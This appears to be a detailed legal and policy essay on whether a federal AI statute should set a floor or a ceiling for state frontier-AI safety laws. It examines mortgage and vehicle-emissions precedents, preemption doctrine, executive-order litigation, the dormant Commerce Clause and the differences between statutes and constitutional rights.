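The same statute set a national minimum. Mortgage lenders must make a reasonable effort to check that a borrower can repay, and federal law limits penalties for early repayment. Many states had already adopted similar protections. States may give consumers more protection than the federal rules do, though the narrower exemption for national banks still applies.

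Dodd-Frank's law-by-law review would suit frontier AI well because there are only three state frontier laws, and a federal agency could study each one before displacing any part of it. Developers just below the computing threshold in the July FRONTIER Act would be exempt, much as national banks were in 2004. As among lenders, competition might then lead larger developers to cut safety work that the federal rules did not require.

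But nobody could repeat these mortgage studies on frontier developers, because there are too few developers and each offers the same model in states with and without a safety law. Harm is also far easier to see in mortgages, where a missed payment appears in the records within months. A weakly regulated AI developer could take an unacceptable risk for years without causing a catastrophe.

Effects across state lines are also larger for AI. Georgia's lending law mostly protected people borrowing against homes in Georgia, so Ohio lost little by letting Georgia experiment, but one state's limit on AI training would affect everyone. The mortgage evidence therefore supports keeping state protections until an adequate federal rule is in place, but it is of little help in deciding whether each state should set its own rules for training.

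### Smokestacks and cars

The Clean Air Act uses both approaches. For factories and power plants, it sets a floor, so states may set stricter emissions limits than the federal government does, but not weaker ones. In 2002, for example, North Carolina ordered its large coal-fired power plants to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by nearly three-quarters by 2013, well beyond what federal law then required.

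But pollution also blew in from other states, and a federal floor alone does not let a state limit emissions from its neighbors' power plants. North Carolina sued the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, and in 2009 won an order requiring better controls at four plants in Tennessee and Alabama. An appeals court reversed the order in 2010. A separate provision of the Clean Air Act requires states to control emissions that significantly worsen the air in states downwind.

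AI has the same gap, since a state with strict laws can't fully protect itself from a model that escapes elsewhere. A federal floor for AI would therefore have to be high enough to protect people outside the state where the danger starts, because stricter laws in their own states would do little to protect them.

Congress set something close to a ceiling on state emission standards for new cars and trucks. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion by Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts the history. After Congress first regulated car emissions in 1965, carmakers faced the prospect of an "anarchic patchwork" of federal and state programs. In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting their own standards, except for California, which had started controlling vehicle pollution statewide ten years earlier.

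California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive preemption. It first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the Clean Air Act's requirements, including that carmakers have enough time to develop the technology. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and has denied only one request in full.

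The test applies to California's standards as a group, so the state can be looser on one pollutant and stricter on another. Congress adopted this version in 1977, partly because California wanted a tighter limit on nitrogen oxides, and that limit made the federal carbon monoxide limit harder to meet. The comparison under the health-privacy rule, by contrast, is between individual provisions.

Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. They must adopt identical standards and give carmakers two years' notice. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards, however many states want stricter rules.

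### What California did with its exemption

The clearest effect was on federal law. The first national emission standards largely borrowed from California's. In 1988 California required new cars to carry computers that detect faults in their pollution controls, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. By May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air agency estimated that the states following these standards accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and other light vehicles, and 25 percent of new heavy vehicles.

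The standards' effect on air quality is harder to measure. *Multiyear Trends in Volatile Organic Compounds in Los Angeles, California* (Warneke et al., 2012) found that concentrations of several organic pollutants, mostly from vehicles, had fallen by about 98 percent since 1960, although the area burned nearly three times as much fuel. Cleaner cars must account for much of the decline. But federal standards tightened over the same decades, often after California's, and no one can observe what would have happened in Los Angeles under federal standards alone. California still has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone, partly because its sunshine helps form smog and its mountains trap it.

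California's exemption worked because carmakers could build one version for California and another for everyone else. George Murphy, a California senator, told Congress in 1967 that the state would be a "testing agent" for the country. A state could also test a reporting rule or an audit for AI developers, but not a limit on training, because there would be no second version of the model to compare.

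The two-standard limit would still be useful. Congress could let one state exceed a federal AI law and let the others copy that state's rules word for word, which would address most of the complaint about fifty different regimes. Choosing the state would be awkward, though. California was a decade ahead in 1967, but in AI it was only months ahead of New York, and Illinois has the strictest law. If Congress chose California, Illinois would have to give up its yearly audits until California adopted them.

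Car exhaust is again easier to measure than AI risk, since an inspector can test it in minutes and no comparable test can show how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. The number of companies is more encouraging, because a few dozen carmakers have managed with two sets of standards for half a century and there are even fewer frontier AI developers.

### The 2025 resolutions against the waivers

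California's exemption depends on federal approval, and in 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to take some of it back. Under the act, Congress can cancel a new federal rule by a simple majority in each chamber, so a Senate filibuster can't stop it, but the president has to sign the resolution. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

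In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers it had granted in 2023 and 2024, describing them as rules. Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, a summary of the court filings, says that the states' complaint cites contrary findings by the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian. Both had concluded that the Act did not cover these waivers. Congress canceled them anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12. They targeted California's standards for:

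- phasing out sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035;
- selling more zero-emission trucks;
- reducing nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines.

The resolutions purport to void the waivers "as if they had never taken effect", according to the National Law Review. That left manufacturers unsure about standards they had been preparing to meet in the 2026 model year.

California and ten other states sued the same day. The federal government argued in its defense that "California lost a vote in Congress," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge," Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reported. But he saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's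 *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. In July an appeals court ruled that groups representing carmakers and dealers could join the case. The suit was still pending in early November 2026.

The EPA tried again on June 12, 2026, sending Congress four more waivers, some dating back to 2009. It sent another two in July. *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (Guillén, 2026) pointed out that carmakers would no longer face any federal or state limit on tailpipe greenhouse gases. This is the worst outcome of a ceiling, in which the federal government abandons its own standard and the states still can't replace it.

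California sued over these waivers too. *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Judge Howell blocked the EPA's move on September 2 while that case continues. By their own text, the waivers were not rules, and Howell found that the EPA could not call them rules for Congress's purposes and avoid court review. On November 4 John Thune and other Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) added that the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the new repeals. The 2025 resolutions remain in effect unless a court strikes them down.

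A federal floor for AI law is safest when states don't need approval to exceed it. If the statute itself preserves stronger state laws, opponents have to amend it, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate. But if each state law needs the Commerce Department's approval, a later administration might call the approvals rules and send them to a friendly Congress to overturn. Any comparisons of state and federal law that the department publishes should therefore be only advisory.

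### What differing state rules cost

A strict rule imposes a burden even if it applies everywhere, and rules that differ from place to place can add to that burden. Only the added burden is a reason for uniformity. Di Maggio and Kermani's figures for the boom show that state lending laws led to fewer mortgages and fewer jobs. But a single national law with the same restrictions would also have held back lending, and some of the lending that followed the exemption ended badly.

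Gasoline gives a better measure of what differences between local rules cost. In the 1990s new clean-air requirements forced some cities to use special blends while others kept ordinary fuel. Brown, Hastings and colleagues (2008), in *Reformulating Competition?*, compared wholesale prices in the two groups before and after the change. The special blends raised prices by about 3 cents a gallon on average, partly because cleaner gasoline costs more to make. The increase varied by about 8 cents between cities and was generally larger where the local blend cut a city off from its neighbors' supply. This variation is more relevant to the preemption dispute than the average, because it suggests that a local rule costs more when neighbors don't share it.

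One safety report can satisfy every state, which is much harder to do with one blend of gasoline. Even so, suppose each of the three state laws required five extra employees, at $400,000 a year each. The total cost would be $6 million a year, or 1.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.06 percent for one with $10 billion. These staffing numbers are invented, but developers could publish real ones. Even if the true cost were three times as high, it would be a weak reason to preempt the current laws.

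A state rule on training could cost far more. If one state required a month of extra testing before developers could train a larger model, they would probably delay the model for the whole country. Compliance salaries would be a very small part of the total, which would depend mostly on how much everyone loses from a month's delay and whether the testing prevents a disaster.

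## How courts would decide whether a state AI law survives

The Due Process Clause has not changed since 1868, yet the Supreme Court was still deciding in 2020 which rights it requires states to respect. Similarly, Congress writes a preemption clause of a sentence or two, companies and states disagree about what it covers, and judges settle the matter one state law at a time. After holding in *Morales* that a federal clause preempted Texas's rules on airfare advertising, the Supreme Court had to interpret the same clause again in 1995 and 2014. Both later cases concerned frequent-flyer programs, which airlines introduced after Congress wrote the clause.

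A developer that objected to one of the duties in SB 53, California's AI law, could ask a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it, or ignore the duty and argue preemption if the state sued. A federal appeals court's ruling binds only the courts in its own region, and California, New York and Illinois are in three different regions. Their nearly identical laws could therefore survive in one state and be preempted in another until the Supreme Court decided the question.

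### From "relating to" to "expressly regulates"

Much depends on the trigger phrase, the few words in a preemption clause that connect a state law to the forbidden subject.

"Relating to" is the broadest preemption phrase in common use. Courts have read it to cover any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. Congress used versions of it to preempt state laws on airline prices and employee benefit plans. Taken literally, the phrase has no limit, since almost everything relates to everything else, so the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *New York State Conference of Blue Cross v. Travelers* (1995). The Court upheld New York's surcharges on hospital bills even though they influenced benefit plans' choice of insurance.

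The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal anti-spam law, uses a much narrower phrase. It displaces a state law that "expressly regulates" the use of email to send commercial messages. On Bullock's reading, a judge checks whether the state law's wording names the subject. A state's general trespass law can still apply to a spammer who overloads someone's servers, because that law does not mention email.

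GAAIA's phrase, "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", lies somewhere between the two. According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent on what it means. They would have to decide whether "specifically" refers to a law's wording or its effects.

Courts would also have to apply a broad definition of development. It covers everything a developer does to a model before release, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

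### A ban on selling pork

*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) is the leading example of a test based on a state law's effect. After an undercover video showed workers abusing cows too sick to stand, California made it a crime for slaughterhouses to butcher animals that could not walk or to sell their meat. Federal rules let slaughterhouses process pigs that could not walk if an inspector approved them, and Congress had barred states from adding requirements on the operations of federally inspected slaughterhouses.

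California argued that its ban on selling the meat was different because it regulated sales, not operations. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", since a company that could not sell the meat had to handle the animals as California wanted. If California's argument worked, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

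The Court did leave the states some room. Several had banned the slaughter of horses for food, and Kagan distinguished those laws because they kept horses out of the slaughterhouse rather than regulating how it treated the animals it received. A state that banned a whole category of AI product, such as romantic chatbots for children, might try to rely on that distinction.

Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to very different laws. Berkeley, California, banned gas pipes in most new buildings. In 2023, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the ban violated a federal law that bars cities from regulating the energy use of certain appliances. The ordinance regulated pipes rather than appliances, but a gas stove can't work without a gas pipe. The same court would hear appeals about SB 53.

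Bullock expects judges to treat GAAIA in this way. On his reading, a state law would probably be preempted if its main effect was to regulate development, or if developers could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. He concedes that the clauses in the earlier cases were broader than GAAIA's. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress chose the word "specifically" to protect laws that affect development only indirectly. But since 2016 the Supreme Court has declined to presume in a state's favor when it interprets an express preemption clause.

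### Three laws under four clauses

The comparison below shows how three kinds of state law would likely fare if Congress either applied one of the three phrases to "the development of any artificial intelligence model" or enacted section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act. The third law is hypothetical. It requires a chatbot's operator to make sure the chatbot never encourages a child to self-harm, which the operator can achieve only by retraining the model.

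| Federal clause | SB 53 | AB 2013 | Chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relating to" development | Falls | Falls | Probably falls |
| "Specifically regulating" development, as a test of effect | Mostly falls | Uncertain | Probably falls |
| "Expressly regulates" development, as a test of wording | Mostly falls | Uncertain | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Mostly falls | Probably survives | Survives |

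SB 53 is the easiest case to decide. Its main duties explicitly concern how developers assess frontier models, so most of it would be preempted under any of these clauses.

It is less certain that GAAIA would preempt SB 53's incident-reporting requirement. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* explains that states could still regulate activities that occur upon or after a model's deployment. If a model injures someone a year after its release, reporting the injury is hardly part of developing the model, so California could argue that its fifteen-day deadline survives for released models. Trahan's office clearly did not intend this, since it lists SB 53 among the laws that GAAIA would make national, but judges give a sponsor's explanation little weight against the text. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by expressly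 barring states from regulating incident reports, including those about deployed models.

Whether GAAIA would displace AB 2013 is a harder question than either side suggests. Bullock considers it almost certain that it would, and Trahan's office agrees. But a developer can comply with AB 2013 by posting a web page, without changing how it trains a model, so the law seems to pass the second half of Bullock's test. A developer challenging the law would have to argue that its main effect is to regulate development, perhaps because a company that must disclose a dataset of pirated books will hesitate to use it. If the sponsors want to displace AB 2013, the safest way is to name it in the statute.

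The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would probably not preempt AB 2013, but the U.S. House of Representatives text uses the clause's widest trigger phrase, "relates to," for disclosures about a model's training. It covers such disclosures when they relate to assessing or reducing catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this includes a summary showing whether its model was trained on papers about engineering viruses. That argument would be weak against AB 2013 as a whole, but stronger against a future California rule that specifically required information about biological data.

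The two kinds of test differ most on the chatbot law. Bullock's real example is Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which he says GAAIA might or might not displace. Such laws regulate the operators of chatbots and don't mention training. If an operator can comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous replies, the law should survive either test. If filters miss too many dangerous replies and only retraining works, the law resembles California's restrictions on pork sales, because complying with a rule about the product then requires changing how it is made.

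A judge would therefore need evidence about how well filters work. That seems a poor basis for deciding whether a child is protected, because the same state law might fail in 2027 and be valid in 2029 if someone built a better filter in between.

Trahan's office says GAAIA would preserve laws on the use of AI, product liability claims and general laws on child sexual abuse material. Bullock points to a Texas law that doesn't fit this assurance because one of its provisions bans *developing* an AI system with the intent to produce such material. Because the Texas law explicitly covers development, it would be preempted even under the anti-spam law's phrase.

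The FRONTIER Act handles child safety better. Its exception for state laws that protect minors mentions content that promotes self-harm. The exception for other rules on the use of AI covers only those that put no substantive obligations on developers about training, evaluation or release. The exception for laws protecting minors has no such condition, so the chatbot law would survive even if retraining were the only way to comply.

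Section 9 of the bill preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers, and the word "target" could still revive the dispute over wording and effect. A state might require safety reports from any company that used more than 10^26 operations to produce a piece of software. The law would not mention AI, but it would apply only to frontier developers. After *National Meat*, a court would probably find that it targets them.

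### How a floor can act as a ceiling

A judge may find implied preemption even when a federal statute contains an express preemption clause and a savings clause. This happened to Alexis Geier, who drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and sued Honda because the car had seat belts but no airbag.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Honda, even though the federal car-safety statute had a savings clause that seems to make federal standards only a minimum. The clause said that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". The Court agreed that this kept the statute's express preemption clause from blocking the lawsuit, but held that it did not prevent implied preemption.

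The Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice among airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices, and phased in the requirement. It wanted to compare the devices and avoid a public backlash against any one of them. A jury verdict that every such car needed an airbag would have been an obstacle to that plan.

Two later decisions limited *Geier*. The first, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), involved a Vermont musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. A jury found the drug's warning inadequate, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it, and the Court upheld the verdict six to three. Wyeth, a brand-name manufacturer, could have strengthened the warning without the FDA's prior approval, unlike the generic drugmakers in *PLIVA*. The FDA had declared in the introduction to a 2006 rule that its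 approval displaced such lawsuits, but the Court gave this statement no weight.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked almost identical to *Geier*. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a minivan, and her family argued that the seat should have had a shoulder belt too. Federal rules had let carmakers install a lap belt with or without a shoulder belt. This time no justice voted for the carmaker. The department had allowed the choice mainly because shoulder belts for those seats did not seem worth the cost, and it did not particularly want a mix of belt types.

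When a federal agency lets companies choose how to comply, that choice can be a minimum that states may exceed or a limit that they may not, depending on why the agency allowed it. Suppose Congress sets minimum requirements for AI and preserves stronger state laws. The Commerce Department then lets developers guard against biological weapons either by removing dangerous material from the training data or by monitoring users, and a state requires both. The state law could survive if the department only meant to set a minimum, but it could be preempted if the department wanted developers to keep the choice.

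If the department explained that it wanted companies to try different methods so that it could compare the results, a developer could cite *Geier* against the state. If the department merely saw no reason to prefer one method, the state could cite *Williamson*. A later administration might also tell the court that the department had wanted variety all along, and in both car cases the justices gave some weight to the federal government's account of its purpose.

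The state would have a better chance than Geier did. A clause that expressly preserves stronger state laws is clearer than one about common-law liability, and the Supreme Court has become more skeptical of obstacle preemption. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), for example, it held that a possible conflict with federal enforcement priorities was not enough to preempt Kansas's identity-theft law.

The July FRONTIER Act has a gap of this kind. Its list of preserved state laws begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the preemption clause in section 9 and does not address implied preemption arising from the rest of the bill. Suppose a licensed assessor concludes that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the model then contributes to a chemical leak that injures sixty people in Ohio. If they sue under Ohio's ordinary product liability law, the developer could argue that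 a verdict against it would upset the balance the federal system had struck. The victims should probably win, because the assessor's finding is much like the FDA's approval in *Wyeth* and the developer was free to add safeguards, but they might spend years litigating the point.

Congress could prevent most of this by drafting more carefully. In *Geier* the Court acknowledged that Congress could write a statute that allows such conflicts, but found no sign that it had done so for cars. A safer clause would provide that nothing in the act, or in any rule, order or license under it, displaces a stronger state requirement, expressly or by implication, unless a developer cannot obey both. It should also state that an option in a federal rule is a minimum and that preserving the developer's choice is not a federal objective.

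The statute should also keep the agency from later changing how far it preempts state law. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 offers a model. It bars the agency concerned from widening or narrowing the preemption clauses of several safety laws through a rule, a preamble or a policy statement. With the same provision in an AI statute, a Commerce Department hostile to state regulation could not turn federal minimum standards into maximum ones by reinterpreting its rules.

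### The president's order and the courts

While Congress debates, the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute. Its December 2025 executive order cannot displace them by itself, because preemption requires an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by Congress. As Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* puts it, "Litigation authority, however, does not substitute for substantive lawmaking authority."

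The Supreme Court enforced this limit against a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom states had convicted without telling them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Court held that his memorandum, although it concerned a treaty obligation, could not override Texas's limits on repeated appeals. An order about start-ups' compliance costs has a weaker claim to override state law because it involves no treaty obligation.

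The order can send lawyers to court. The Justice Department memo that created the AI Litigation Task Force directs it to challenge state laws on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, among other grounds. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, predicted that the task force would find few promising cases, because few federal rules on AI existed for a state law to conflict with, and a company with a good preemption claim could already have sued. He also noted that a leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 by name, while the published version singled out only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

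Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block a Colorado law that required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in matters such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation.

According to Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the federal government argued that the law violated equal protection by pressing companies to adjust their systems according to people's demographic traits. There was a procedural reason to choose that claim, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an automatic right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The government did not make the commerce argument that the memo puts first, though xAI's own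 complaint includes a Commerce Clause claim.

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments, but the federal government and xAI have kept Colorado from enforcing its law for months. The state agreed to a pause, which the court approved on April 27. Colorado may not enforce the law, or a replacement passed in the same session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until the state finishes writing its regulations. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed the original law by July and replaced it with a milder one. By mid-November, the only new docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

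Minnesota banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds days before the ban took effect on August 1. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department supported the company with a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without joining the case.

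On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. xAI appealed the same day.

The Justice Department does not appear to have brought its own case against a state AI law, and neither of these two cases involves a frontier safety law. The closest test so far is xAI's separate suit against AB 2013, which also relies on free speech and other constitutional rights. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block that law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) shows that the company's appeal was before the Ninth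 Circuit in July, when a free-speech group filed a brief supporting the law.

The order may have had more influence on states that need federal money. Bullock thought its threat to withhold grants was the part most likely to affect legislation, especially in smaller conservative states. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

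### The Commerce Clause after *Ross*

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that it makes some state AI laws unconstitutional.

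The best-known recent case concerns another California pork law. In 2018 the state's voters banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers who had no vote on it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let the law stand. The ban in *National Meat* had failed because Congress had barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses, but no federal statute blocked the 2018 ban.

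The pork producers mainly argued that a state may not pass laws whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. Advocates of a national AI law make much the same complaint about California, so *Ross* is a serious obstacle to challenging the state's AI laws in court on that ground.

Bullock concludes that a state law will generally survive unless it deliberately favors local businesses, which the frontier laws do not do. He is probably right about the result, but *Ross* was closer than his summary suggests. The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the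 boxes could carry Arizona's name, which would have meant building a packing plant for about $200,000.

Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep this balancing test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, did not think a judge could weigh financial costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty.

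A judge would have to guess at the benefit of a published safety plan, because nobody can estimate how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. An AI developer could still argue that safety is easier to weigh than cruelty, since people can count deaths and property damage. Andreessen Horowitz contends that laws such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment for legislators, and that the Court in *Pike* treated safety as a proper subject for local rules. The burden of complying with the three frontier laws is also small.

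Courts can strike down a state law even when it concerns safety. Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers crossing between the two states had to stop and change them. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. No two state laws on frontier AI conflict like that today. But if one state required developers to remove all virology from their training data and another required them to keep it so that models could recognize dangerous requests, a developer could not satisfy both with one model.

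The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that companies can now adapt online products to each state. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online because websites could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else. In 2025 the Supreme Court recognized how much the internet had changed when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, but the essay reasonably applies its reasoning about technology to commerce. The argument works well for a chatbot's features, which a company can switch off in one state. It does not help a state that tries to control training, so a strict limit on training would be the best target for a Commerce Clause challenge.

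Congress could remove that risk for laws it wants states to keep, because it may authorize states to burden interstate commerce in ways that courts would otherwise forbid, but it has to do so explicitly. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), a clause in a federal statute preserved some state authority over electricity, and New Hampshire relied on it to keep cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected state law only from preemption by that statute. A federal AI floor that merely said it did not preempt stronger state laws would leave them open to challenge for burdening interstate commerce. To protect them from that challenge too, Congress would have to say that it authorizes those laws even if they burden interstate commerce.

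## Where an AI statute differs from a constitutional right

A federal AI law would be a statute governing private companies, while an incorporated right is a constitutional limit on governments. This difference affects how Congress should write the law and whom it would protect. AI companies can also invoke incorporated rights against the states, because companies hold those rights too.

### Limits on governments, duties on companies

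The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states and people acting on their authority, a principle lawyers call the *state-action rule*. The Supreme Court applied it in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), when it struck down, eight to one, Congress's 1875 ban on racial discrimination in inns, theaters and public transport. In one of the five cases, Sallie Robinson, a Black woman, and her husband had sued under the ban after a railroad conductor in Tennessee kept her out of the ladies' car. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that "individual invasion of individual rights is not the subject-matter" of the amendment.

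If a frontier model helps someone poison an Ohio town's water supply, the developer has not violated the residents' constitutional rights, and neither has Ohio by failing to regulate the developer. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin officials had heard repeatedly that a father was beating his small son but left the boy with him, and a later beating caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause does not require a state to protect people from private violence.

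Incorporation therefore could not have produced a rule like SB 53. A legislature has to create the duty, as Congress did for hotels and restaurants in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress relied on its power over interstate commerce, and the Court upheld the Act that year. The Act is a closer model for an AI floor than *Gideon* because it regulates private businesses and preserves state civil rights laws that are consistent with its purposes. Many states ban more kinds of discrimination than federal law does.

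### How easily each can disappear

Only a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court decision overruling its precedent can remove an incorporated right. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and 38 states. Congress could repeal an AI statute by a simple majority in each chamber if the president agreed.

In practice, the gap in durability between a federal statute and a constitutional right is narrower. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that a new attempt to block state AI laws would probably need 60 votes in the Senate unless its sponsors could attach it to a budget bill. The same 60-vote threshold would protect a federal safety law from repeal. But five justices can end a constitutional right. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court withdrew the right to abortion 49 years after recognizing it.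 That right was not in the Bill of Rights, but it rested on the same Due Process Clause as the incorporated rights.

Congress can also leave a statute in place and stop paying for the office that administers it. A legislature can underfund public defenders too, but a defendant who gets no lawyer can ask a court to overturn the conviction. People whom an unstaffed AI office failed to protect would have no comparable remedy.

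Being easy to amend is mostly an advantage for an AI statute. The Supreme Court took 21 years to overrule *Betts*, and a computing threshold could be out of date in three. Repeal is riskier if the statute set a ceiling on state laws than if it set a floor, because a floor would have left stronger state laws in force throughout. State laws displaced by a ceiling would probably become enforceable again, as state insolvency laws did after Congress repealed its bankruptcy act in 1878. The Court confirmed that revival in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886). By then, however, California might have closed the office that received incident reports, and other states might never have written laws of their own.

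### Who pays for a state's stronger rule

When New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to follow *Leon*, the burden fell mainly on New Jersey, whose voters could have amended the state constitution, and the decision had little effect on people in New York.

Unlike a state's denial of a constitutional right, a state limit on training an AI model would affect everyone who uses the model, including people in other states. This is the most important practical difference between AI preemption and incorporation, but it does not apply to reporting rules, which leave the model unchanged.

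A state that leaves an AI developer unsupervised exposes the whole country to the risk of an accident, whereas a state that gives criminal suspects only the rights the federal Constitution requires does little harm to its neighbors.

### When one person's protection is another's burden

Constitutional rights also conflict, and courts have a method for resolving those conflicts. *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) began when a guard told high-school students to leave a California mall where they were collecting signatures on a petition about a United Nations resolution. The First Amendment did not protect them, because the Supreme Court had held in 1972 that it gives no right to hand out leaflets in a private mall. California's highest court nevertheless ruled for the students under the state constitution.

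The mall's owner argued that this stronger speech right violated his federal rights to control his property and to stay silent. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because he had opened the mall to the public, could set reasonable rules about when and where people petitioned, and could post a sign disowning their message. California had limited his control over the mall, but not enough to violate the minimum rights that federal law guaranteed him.

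Montana lost *Espinoza v. Montana Department of Revenue* (2020). The state gave a tax credit of up to $150 to people who donated to private-school scholarships, and Kendra Espinoza wanted to use the scholarships at a Christian school. Montana's constitution forbids public aid to religious schools, so the state's highest court ended the program. Montana defended its rule as a stricter separation of church and state than the federal Constitution requires. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that this stricter separation violated the First Amendment by discriminating against religious families and schools.

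Together, the cases allow a state to favor one party as long as it does not breach a federal minimum that protects someone else. An AI statute could work the same way, with one federal minimum for disclosure and another for keeping hazardous details secret. The conflict between these interests is therefore more a drafting problem than a reason to reject federal minimums. The Constitution already sets a minimum for AI developers, whose property and speech rights no state may override.

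### What Congress may not order a state to do

*Gideon* required Florida to provide lawyers, but Congress could not use its commerce power to make Florida regulate AI companies, because the Supreme Court does not let Congress commandeer state governments. *New York v. United States* (1992) struck down a federal requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress wished or take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) struck down a federal requirement that local law-enforcement officers run background checks on handgun buyers.

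*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) extended this rule to orders *not* to do something. A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting. Two decades later, New Jersey passed a law to allow it, but sports leagues sued and blocked the law. In 2014 the legislature instead repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks. Lower courts held that even a repeal amounted to authorization. In effect, Congress was requiring New Jersey to keep a criminal law that its legislature had voted to repeal.

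In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law on sports betting. Justice Alito wrote that Congress lacks "the power to issue direct orders to the governments of the States", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Supreme Court Rules for Federalism in Sports Betting Case*. Within a year, six states had legalized sports betting, according to the reference article *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)*.

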